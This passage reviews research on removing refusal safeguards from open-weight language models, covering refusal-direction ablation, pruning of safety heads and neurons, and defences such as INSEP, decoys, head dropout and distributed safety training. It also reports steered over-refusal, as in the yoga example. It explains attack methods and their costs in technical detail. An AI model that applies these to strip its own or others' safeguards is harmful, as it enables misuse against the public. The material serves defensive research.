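The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average residual stream on harmful and on harmless requests, recorded just after each request ends:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction.

To ablate the direction, researchers change every state x of the residual stream. The number r̂·x gives the state's position along the direction, and

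x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

is the same state with that part taken out. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (0, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The position of the state (4, 3) along this direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Taking out 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose position along the direction is zero. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was.

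If the model stops refusing when researchers remove the direction, the direction is necessary for refusal. They can also add the direction to the model's activity during harmless requests, and if the model then refuses those requests, the direction is sufficient for refusal.

### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one of Google's Gemma models replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

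Some models could evidently still refuse without the direction if something else prompted them to. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, ablating the direction gave attack success rates of 75% to 84% in three Qwen models. In three Llama-2 models the rate was 61% to 80%, but only 4% to 23% when the models also received their default system prompt, a standing set of instructions that here included safety guidelines. The system prompt gives little protection against someone who has the weights, since they can leave it out.

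Ablation had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

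People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, but finding the direction made removal easier. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5, and their method needs no examples of harmful answers. The technique became known as abliteration. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) report in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that thousands of models altered this way are now public.

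An attacker who can only send requests may suppress the refusal direction without knowing that it exists. The evidence comes from only one string of characters and one model, the smallest Qwen. Adding the string to harmful requests brought activity along the refusal direction close to the level for harmless ones.

It is less clear why refusal became so concentrated. One explanation is that standard refusals are short and formulaic, so a single strong signal is enough to produce them. Another is that the direction existed before safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions from safety-trained models also work in base models. Strengthening an existing signal would be an easy way to install refusal. However, neither explanation is based on an experiment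 that varied the pressure to preserve quality.

### One direction or several

Taking the average difference between two sets of requests always gives a single vector, so this method cannot show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to search for any direction that stops refusals when removed, causes them when added, and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

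They found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to each other. Every mixture in the cone controls refusal.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model refuses whenever two quantities in its residual stream, A and B, add up to more than 5, and that a harmful request gives each of them the value 3. The total is 6, so the model refuses. Removing either quantity leaves 3, and the model complies. More generally, removing a direction that combines A and B with weights a and b, where a² + b² = 1, leaves a total of

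6 − 3(a + b)².

If neither weight is negative, the total is between 0 and 3, so the mixture always stops the refusal. If the weights are equal and opposite, the total stays at 6, so the refusal remains.

In this example, having two directions gives the model no protection, because an attacker only has to find one of them or any mixture of the two. If either quantity could trigger a refusal on its own, the attacker would have to remove both. A cone therefore makes the attacker's search easier, and it makes the defender's work harder because hiding one direction may leave many others that the attacker can use.

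Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that are independent in a stronger sense than being at right angles. They counted two directions as independent only if removing one didn't change how strongly the model used the other in later layers. They found several such directions and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But the directions could also be independent inputs to one decision. A and B are independent in this sense too, and whether the model refuses still depends on a single sum.

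Their search also shows that the difference of means locates refusal only approximately. Ablating it lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating an optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, optimised directions reduced this drop by 40% on average, so an attacker who locates refusal more precisely does less damage to the rest of the model.

Joad and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests, and requests that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

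Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The test set had 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified models refused half of each. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of both kinds. Results were similar in a Llama and a Qwen model, except that the direction for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen. The wording of the refusals differed between directions. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

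Removing the directions gave different results. The table shows how many requests, from a pool covering all the categories, the models stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from one category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Estimated from a mixture of all 11 | 81% | 70% | 87% |

A direction from a single category mostly transferred poorly to the others, but a direction from a varied sample removed most refusals of every kind. Joad and colleagues explain this by decomposing the directions into finer units. They find a core of units that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of units that affect only particular subjects or styles. Averaging over varied requests presumably keeps the core and cancels much of the tail.

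For an attacker, the variety of the examples matters more than the number of distinct directions. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from four collections, which may be why one direction was enough. A defender who tests a model only against a direction derived from one narrow category of requests could easily overestimate the model's robustness.

### Spreading refusal over longer answers

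If short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal, longer and more varied ones might spread it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They had GPT-4o respond to 4,289 harmful requests with extended refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical explanation. They then added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers and fine-tuned three small models on the mixture.

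They then estimated new refusal directions in each fine-tuned model and removed the one that reduced refusals most, as long as at least 70% of the model's answers stayed coherent. The table shows how many of 550 harmful questions each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary refusals, before and after ablation | Extended refusals, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
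| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 points in the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by between about half a point and 1.3 points. Users also have to read longer refusals, which Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

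Ablation also did more damage to the models with extended refusals. The Llama model's MMLU score fell by 4.6 points, from 46.4 to 41.8, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary version. The smallest Qwen model lost 5.2 points instead of 1.3, although the larger one lost only 0.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with the model's other abilities. If so, an attacker who reduces refusals also makes the model worse, which is what a developer would want from spreading a safeguard.

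The evidence that refusal has spread across several directions is indirect. The attack looks for the refusal direction at the end of the request, but an extended refusal opens with a neutral overview, so the model may no longer have to decide by then whether to refuse. The decision could have moved to a later point in the answer and still be carried by a single direction there. To tell whether refusal has spread or moved, researchers would have to look for a direction during the answer or remove several directions at once. Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one at a time. Some of the apparent refusals may also be broken answers, because 11% of the ablated Llama model's replies were incoherent.

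### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, blurs the trace that the attack relies on. For each request, let p be the position of the model's activity along the refusal direction, so p = r̂·x. The separability of harmful and harmless requests at a given layer is

d = (mean of p over harmful requests − mean of p over harmless requests)² / (variance of p over harmful requests + variance of p over harmless requests).

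If the two means are 5 and 1 and each variance is 1, the separability is 4² / 2 = 8. If training brings the means to 2.0 and 1.8, the separability falls to 0.2² / 2 = 0.02, and the two groups overlap almost completely. Shrinking all the model's activity by the same factor would not reduce the measure, because halving every p would divide both the numerator and the denominator by four.

INSEP trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. At each step, it draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It then re-estimates the refusal direction from these, as an attacker with the finished model would, and adjusts the add-on to make the two groups harder to tell apart. Three other terms in the training objective train the model to keep refusing the harmful requests it refused before, keep answering the harmless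 ones, and refuse even after an opening that agrees to help.

In a Llama model with one billion parameters, a harmful request lay further along the refusal direction than a harmless one in 99.7% of pairs before training and 48.8% after, which is about chance. The model's protection seems to come from the separability term. When Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the average harm score after ablation was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the full method.

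The defended model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Another direction, which accounts for how the activity varies, put them in the right order in 99.9% of pairs. But removing this direction did not stop the defended model from refusing. The harm score was 0.04, compared with 0.40 for the same attack on the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues point out that this direction already separates the requests at the model's first layer, so it probably reflects the requests' subject matter rather than a decision to refuse.

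These tests rule out one other place where refusal might have moved, but they don't show what it now depends on. The blurring is also partly limited to the token position used in training. INSEP normally trains on activity at the last token of a request. An attacker who could choose among the last five tokens raised the worst-case harm score to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

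After extended-refusal training, the averages for harmful and harmless requests remained far apart even once the attack had removed a direction, so an attacker could still see a difference but gained little from removing it. INSEP, by contrast, nearly eliminates that difference. Brugere and colleagues did not include extended refusals in their experiments, so there is no direct comparison of how strong the two remedies are.

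### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit the weights and one that supplies the opening words of the answer. They trained every defence three times on each model and repeated most of the attacks with different samples of requests.

Because the classifier that scored harm also gives low scores to broken or evasive answers, the researchers combined safety and quality in one score:

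composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of the original MMLU score kept).

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Taking the lowest of the three prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. The last factor cannot exceed 1.

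The ART defence trains a model to keep refusing while a simulated attacker removes the refusal direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes AMRA, which replaces the activity that leads to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to recognise them.

| Defence | Harm, average of five attacks | Lowest quality measure | Share of MMLU kept | Composite |
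|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.607 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.470 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.419 |

AMRA has the lowest harm score in the table, but only about half of its replies were coherent and addressed the question. Other models had more extreme cases. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, lowered the harm score to 0.003 on the smallest Llama model, but the model then refused more than 85% of harmless requests.

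INSEP's composite score averaged 0.799 over the eight models. The next best defence, circuit breakers, which divert a model's internal activity away from states that lead to harmful answers, scored 0.563, and the undefended models scored 0.469. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model. Against the most successful attack on each model, INSEP scored 0.741, ART 0.403 and the undefended models 0.170.

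INSEP's lead varied between models. On Mistral-7B it scored 0.629 and ART 0.614, a difference within the margin of error, and on Phi-4 it refused about 22% of harmless requests. The comparison also favours INSEP in some ways. Its designers chose the composite score, had to reconstruct three of the rival methods without public code, and trained INSEP specifically against supplied openings. But leaving out that attack hardly changes the result. INSEP then scores 0.789 and the next best defence 0.540. The rivals mostly improved when Brugere and colleagues tuned the rivals' settings on Qwen2.5-7B, but the best of them reached 0.763, below INSEP's score without tuning.

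Truong had reported modest gains for AMRA: refusals after ablation rose by 2.16 points on one model and 14.70 on another. The larger gain came with a greater loss of quality. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, AMRA averaged 0.378, below the undefended models.

### Attackers who try again

Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a direction that works on the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues ran this kind of search on undefended models. It doesn't rely on the difference of means, so removing that difference might not help. Results for other defences suggest that repeated attempts matter a lot.

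Muhamed and colleagues designed a defence that uses a decoy to mislead an attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. They rewrite a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests produce a large signal at right angles to that direction. This decoy dominates the difference of means, so an attacker who removes that difference removes mostly the decoy. In its simplest form, the defence changes one neuron in each layer it targets. It is highly concentrated, but attackers have difficulty finding the altered neurons because they have to search with the misleading estimate.

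Four defences were tested on Llama-3-8B, where ablating the refusal direction succeeds 85% of the time without a defence. One attacker estimated the direction once, while another did so repeatedly, each time removing what it had found and measuring what was left.

| Defence | Attack success, one estimate | Attack success, repeated estimates (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% |
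| Decoy signal | 1.8% | 65% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) | 4.4% | 60% |
| Representation bending (RepBend) | 4.8% | 58% |

(The decoy figures are for two versions of the method, with one and with eight groups of neurons.) All four defences look almost perfect against the first attacker and fail more than half the time against the second. They still left the second attacker with a less useful model, because the attack made the models worse at conversation. RepBend's score on a ten-point test fell from 7.7 before the attack to 6.2 after the last round.

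A decoy spread over more directions covers more of them but is weaker in each. If its total strength is fixed at B and shared equally among k directions, each has a strength of B/√k, so a decoy spread over four directions has half the strength in each that it would have in one. Muhamed and colleagues found the predicted effect when they went from one group of decoy neurons to four. The success rate of attacks on one direction rose from 10% to 27%, while that of attacks on 16 directions fell from 5% to 2%. As in the steganography game, the best amount of spreading depends on what the opponent does.

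Muhamed and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches over many changes to the weights. It succeeded 18% of the time against the decoy and 1.3% against RepBend, which involves training the whole model. They suggest that training spreads refusal over many parameters, while their own direct edit is easier to locate. But the same attack succeeded 85% of the time against ReFAT, which also relies on training, so training does not reliably spread refusal in a way that resists attack.

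*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal, and tries to ensure that the content they then extract from the model is false.

Attackers can also use harmful fine-tuning, which doesn't require estimating a direction. Brugere and colleagues left it out of their main comparison but tested it briefly on the smallest Llama model. The harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. None of the seven defences lowered the score by more than about 0.02, and four raised it slightly.

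## Safety that rests on a few attention heads and neurons

A direction in the residual stream has no effect until an attention head or neuron writes to it, and an attacker who has the weights can switch off any head or neuron. Researchers have measured how many of these a model can lose before it stops refusing, and several groups have tried to train models to keep refusing after losing more of them.

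### The part of refusal that attackers can cut out

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight matters for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that mattered for the first and not much for the second. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to more than 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. (Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, so the rate may include some useless answers.)

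The second condition is essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, whether or not other abilities also needed them, the model stopped refusing but its accuracy fell to about 35%. The 3% is therefore only the part of refusal that little else depends on, which is why an attacker can remove it with little damage to the model's other abilities. Refusal also uses weights outside the 3%. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model first has to understand the request, and it does this with the same weights that it uses for everything else. Wei and colleagues suggest making the 3% harder to isolate.

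Other counts differ but are also low. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. Those neurons overlapped considerably with the ones that matter for helpfulness, though safety and helpfulness needed different patterns of activity. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that safety neurons made up less than 1% of all parameters and were mostly in the attention layers. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found safety easier to separate from general ability in the feed-forward layers. The percentages and locations evidently depend on the method used.

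If refusal depends on a known set of weights, a developer might try to protect it by freezing those weights. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless examples is known to weaken refusals. Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights most important for safety would prevent this in the smaller Llama-2 model.

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
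|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against very small amounts of training. After training on 100 examples, the model lost most of its refusals even though two thirds of its weights, including those that mattered most for safety, had not changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. The result is strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove a safeguard without changing the weights that store it.

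### Fifty heads out of 1,024

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in four chat models, three of which have 1,024 heads each. For each harmful request, they measured how strongly each head's output lay along the refusal direction and switched off the heads with the highest scores. With 50 heads off, Llama-3 fluently answered a request it had previously refused. In examples from the other three models, switching off 20 to 40 heads was enough. The models' text became very short or incoherent only when around 200 heads were off.

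Mostly the same heads ranked highly across requests. In Llama-2, a few ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests in the test. But Huang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each request, so the figure of 50 doesn't refer to one fixed set of heads that disables all refusals.

How heads are ranked also matters. Wei and colleagues ranked them by how well their activity distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. More than half of the heads did this with over 95% accuracy, yet removing the best ones was a less effective attack than removing the isolated weights. Information about whether a request is harmful seems to be available almost everywhere in the network, but far fewer components seem to be involved in turning that information into a refusal.

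Attackers who can only send requests may also be suppressing these heads. Huang and colleagues added up the scores of the eight highest-ranking heads and found lower totals for requests disguised by known attacks than for the same requests asked plainly. But anything that stops a model from recognising a harmful request could lower the scores, so this doesn't show that the attacks act on the heads themselves.

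It is hard to tell from existing models whether dispersing safety heads makes a model safer. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) compared three models, and the one with the most dispersed safety heads resisted the paper's attack best. But the models also differed in design and training, and any of these differences could explain the result.

### Training with half the heads missing

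A better test is to spread the safeguard in a given model and see what changes. Huang and colleagues do this with Attention Head-level Dropout, which works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and a response to it that the model wrote earlier, normally a refusal.
2. Switch off each head in every layer with probability one half, and double the output of the remaining heads to keep the total signal about the same size.
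3. Adjust the weights to make the same response more likely without the missing heads.
4. Train on harmless requests with all the heads working, so that ordinary answers stay as they were.
5. Repeat with a new random choice of heads each time.

The quantity that training minimises is

0.2 × E[−log P½(y | x)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where x and y are a harmful request and its response, x′ and y′ are a harmless request and its answer, and P½ is the model's probability when a random half of its heads are off.

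This should spread refusal across several heads. If refusal depended on a single head, the model would be unable to refuse in half of the training passes. If any one of ten heads were enough, the model would be unable to refuse only when all ten were missing, which would happen in one pass out of 1,024. Training therefore rewards having several heads that can each produce a refusal.

After this training, Huang and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction and ranked the heads again. The share of harmful answers rose much more slowly than before as they switched heads off. The models also resisted four attacks that only reword or add to the request. These attacks had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time on the original models. They succeeded at most 2% of the time on three of the trained models and up to 21% on the fourth, Qwen-2.

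Spreading had little effect on quality. The largest clear drop was on a test of school science questions, where Llama-2's score fell from 44.2% to 41.7%. On a set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, refusal rates rose or fell by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The main weakness of the evidence is that Huang and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same examples with every head working. Extra training on refusals may explain part of the improvement.

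### Relearning refusal without its main neurons

Random dropout may take a long time to remove exactly the units that matter. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a method called *Distributed Safety Alignment* in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. It finds the neurons that refusal depends on most, then trains the model without them.

To find them, Xie and colleagues give the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. The refusal loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the refusal, so a high loss means that the model is unlikely to refuse. For a neuron i with activation aᵢ, the score is

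Sᵢ = average of max(0, −aᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ),

taken over all requests and token positions. The derivative ∂L/∂aᵢ measures how the loss responds to a small increase in the activation. Switching the neuron off changes its activation by −aᵢ, so the product estimates how much the loss would rise. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 2. If the derivative is −0.3, switching the neuron off should raise the loss by 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal and scores 0.6. If the derivative is +0.3, switching it off should make refusal more likely, and it scores zero.

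The 8,000 neurons with the highest scores stay switched off throughout the training that follows. (Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Xie and colleagues study most closely, has about 530,000.) At every token, the program also switches off each of the other neurons with a probability of 15%, and scales up the rest to compensate. The training loss is

L_safe + 0.5 × L_gen,

where L_safe is the average refusal loss on harmful requests and L_gen is the corresponding loss for good answers to harmless ones. The program calculates both with the neurons missing, so the model has to relearn refusal elsewhere and keep its other abilities while doing so. When training ends, all the neurons come back on and the model runs normally.

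The random part is there because refusal might otherwise settle on another small group. Xie and colleagues explain its effect with a simplified model in which each neuron j adds an amount cⱼ to the model's preference for refusing. Dropping neurons with probability p makes the total fluctuate, with a variance of

p / (1 − p) × Σ cⱼ².

If a single neuron contributes 10, the sum of squares is 100. If 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, the total is still 10 but the sum of squares is 1, so the variance is a hundred times smaller. Large fluctuations raise the average loss, which pushes training towards many small contributions. An attacker who removed ten neurons would then remove a tenth of the total instead of all of it. Xie and colleagues present this as a local explanation, not a guarantee about real networks.

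*NeuronGuard* (2026) deals with the same problem by identifying the most important neurons again at regular intervals and suppressing whichever ones have taken over.

### From confined to spread

Xie and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, ranging roughly from those with safety confined to a few neurons to those with safety spread more widely. One version had extra training only in its safety neurons, and another had ordinary safety training. A third was trained with SafeNeuron, an earlier method that holds the identified safety neurons fixed and trains the rest of the model to refuse as well. The strongest pruning test switches off about 3,700 neurons, chosen separately for each version by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each version answered harmfully, and its scores on three general tests.

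| Version | Harmful answers, intact | Harmful answers, pruned | Science questions | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 279 | 59.2% | 73.6% | 46.5% |
| Safety neurons tuned | 16 | 273 | 59.0% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary safety training | 0 | 245 | 59.7% | 78.0% | 51.8% |
| SafeNeuron | 0 | 183 | 58.4% | 71.0% | 51.0% |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | 0 | 9 | 62.6% | 80.7% | 52.0% |

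Ordinary safety training eliminated harmful answers from the intact model but left it almost as fragile to pruning as before. A developer who tests only normal behaviour would not be able to tell the last three versions apart, because they behave differently only when pruned.

A plausible explanation for SafeNeuron's middling result is that its safety neurons can't change during training but still work, so the model can keep refusing with them and training does little to build an alternative. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) makes a similar point about its own method, which gradually removes safety neurons during training and restores them at the end. The method removes the most important neurons first, because a model that still refuses well has little to learn from more safety training.

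On eight other language models, Distributed Safety Alignment left between 3 and 37 harmful answers after pruning. But the size of the improvement overstates how much spreading refusal contributed. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with no neurons missing, or with only one of the two kinds of disruption, the pruned model gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers. Plain fine-tuning therefore accounts for at least 241 of the 270 harmful answers that the full method prevented. It may have spread refusal to some extent by itself, but the deliberate disruption prevented at most 29 more harmful answers.

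Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a separate experiment, reported in *Mask2Shield*. They also trained a model to refuse while its safety neurons were off, but left all the neurons on for harmless requests. They compared this with the same training with no neurons off, and with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons off. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 313 after pruning.

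| Model | No mask | Random mask | Mask on safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 225 | 217 | 4 |

Here the result depended almost entirely on which neurons were chosen. A small random mask rarely hits the neurons that refusal depends on, so the model can keep using them. Attention Head-level Dropout is also random, but it removes half of the heads at a time and constantly changes which ones. Ying and colleagues trained much more gently than Xie and colleagues, using 600 harmful requests instead of 2,000 and much smaller steps. Even without a mask, heavy fine-tuning may rearrange refusal enough to defeat pruning, while light fine-tuning may leave it where it was. This would reconcile the two results, but neither group tested it.

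### Other ways of finding the safeguard

A model trained to survive one method of choosing which neurons to prune might fail against another. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the circuit-breaker defence on Llama-3-8B, one pruning attack produced an average harm score of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another produced 0.79.

Xie and colleagues therefore tried three attacks that use different methods from the main test to select targets. The table shows the number of harmful answers, out of 313, before and after their training.

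| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning guided by the effect on the loss | 238 → 9 | 305 → 15 |
| Pruning guided by weights and activity | 87 → 4 | 303 → 9 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 299 → 289 | 133 → 17 |

The first two attacks became almost useless. But they were not fully independent tests, because Xie and colleagues justify switching off 8,000 neurons partly by the results of these same attacks. With only 1,000 neurons off, the model gave no harmful answers on the main test, but the second attack in the table still succeeded 168 times. That version also answered only 32.5% of harmless requests, which partly explains its perfect score on the main test.

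Removing the refusal direction still worked on Qwen2.5-7B nearly every time. Refusal in this model now uses many more neurons, but they apparently all write to the same direction, so an attacker can remove that direction without finding any of them. A developer who measured concentration only by counting neurons would have concluded that the safeguard was spread out.

Spreading refusal over neurons sometimes protects against this attack as well. It did in Llama-3.2-3B, although ordinary safety training had already reduced the number of harmful answers from 133 to 55. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report larger gains. On four models, including a newer Qwen, removing the refusal direction gave harm scores of 0.57 to 0.80 before their training and 0.05 to 0.30 after. They train models by comparing safe answers with unsafe ones, while Xie and colleagues train only on safe ones, but no experiment shows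 whether this explains the larger gains.

### Pruning again and again

An attacker can also prune a model, look for the neurons that have taken over refusal, and prune those too. Xie and colleagues ran two more rounds of this on their version of Qwen2.5-7B. The number of harmful answers rose from 9 to 38 once they had removed 7,401 neurons, and to 39 with 10,191. The most important neurons were in different places each round, which suggests that refusal had several routes and had not simply moved to a new one.

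They also counted how many neurons they had to remove before the model's tendency to refuse weakened by a set amount. The original model reached that point after 183 neurons and the trained one after 8,004, about 44 times as many. Both are small shares of the network, roughly 0.03% and 1.5% of its neurons. Because 8,004 is very close to the 8,000 neurons that were missing during training, the model may have learned to tolerate only about as much damage as it was trained with.

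Removing more neurons can break a model before an attacker gets much harmful help from it. Ying and colleagues removed growing shares of the highest-scoring neurons from a small Llama model that they had trained. With 5% removed, the model gave 18 harmful answers out of 313, and only 68% of its replies were still valid text. With 10% removed, none of its replies were valid text.

The protection is weaker in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which tests another form of training on four models. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing safety neurons raised the attack success rate to 88% and lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 13%. After the training, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 25%.

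### What spreading costs

Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all three general tests in the table rose after Distributed Safety Alignment. Spreading safety out probably did not cause the gains, because ordinary safety training also raised the school mathematics score by more than four points and the TruthfulQA score by more than five. The training data also included general reasoning questions, which could have helped with the science and mathematics tests.

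The trained model also refused only 4.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 4.0% for the original and 36.8% for the version with only its safety neurons tuned. Strengthening the existing neurons was therefore less robust than spreading refusal over new ones, and it made the model refuse more harmless questions.

Some other models lost more accuracy after the training by Ying and colleagues. In school mathematics, Gemma-7B fell from 33.2% to 26.5% and Phi-4 from 90.2% to 88.3%. Most of the Qwen and Llama models they tested kept their scores or lost little.

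Distributed Safety Alignment took about 16 minutes on Qwen2.5-7B, including the search for the important neurons, and adds no compute when the model runs. But the training adjusts about 75% of the model's parameters. A safeguard can evidently change most of the network while using little compute and barely reducing quality.

Two of these experiments also varied the pressure to preserve quality, which few studies of safeguards do. Ying and colleagues removed the part of their training that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's. If that pressure had been concentrating refusal, removing it should have made the models much harder to attack. The number of harmful answers after pruning fell from 2 to 0 in one model and from 7 to 1 in another, and stayed at 4 in the third. Refusal phrases also appeared in 27 to 73 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems, up from none.

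Xie and colleagues varied the weight on harmless answers from 0 to 2 and found the model most robust at 0.5, not at 0. Both groups tested models that were already learning to refuse with neurons missing. The pressure could still matter in ordinary safety training, which doesn't push the model to spread refusal across more neurons.

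## Unlearning confined to a few layers

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually still contains the information requested, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may obtain it. Developers use unlearning to remove the information itself. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) define unlearning as updating a model's weights so that the model loses access to potentially harmful information. They say a good method should have little effect on general ability and leave none of that information recoverable by fine-tuning or any other strategy.

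One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes only three layers of the network. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of RMU, along with a test of hazardous knowledge made up of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but leave out the most sensitive facts. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. On a web page of the same name, the Center for AI Safety wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model altogether, while existing safeguards only teach the model to suppress it.

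### Sending hazardous text to one point

RMU requires two collections of text. The forget set covers the hazardous subject, and the retain set is ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles. The developer chooses one layer, a random direction u and a scale c, and keeps all three fixed. Training then minimises

E_forget[‖M(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²],

where M(t) is the model's internal activity at token t after the chosen layer, M₀(t) is the original model's activity at the same place, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes activity on hazardous text towards the fixed vector c·u. The second holds activity on ordinary text where it was.

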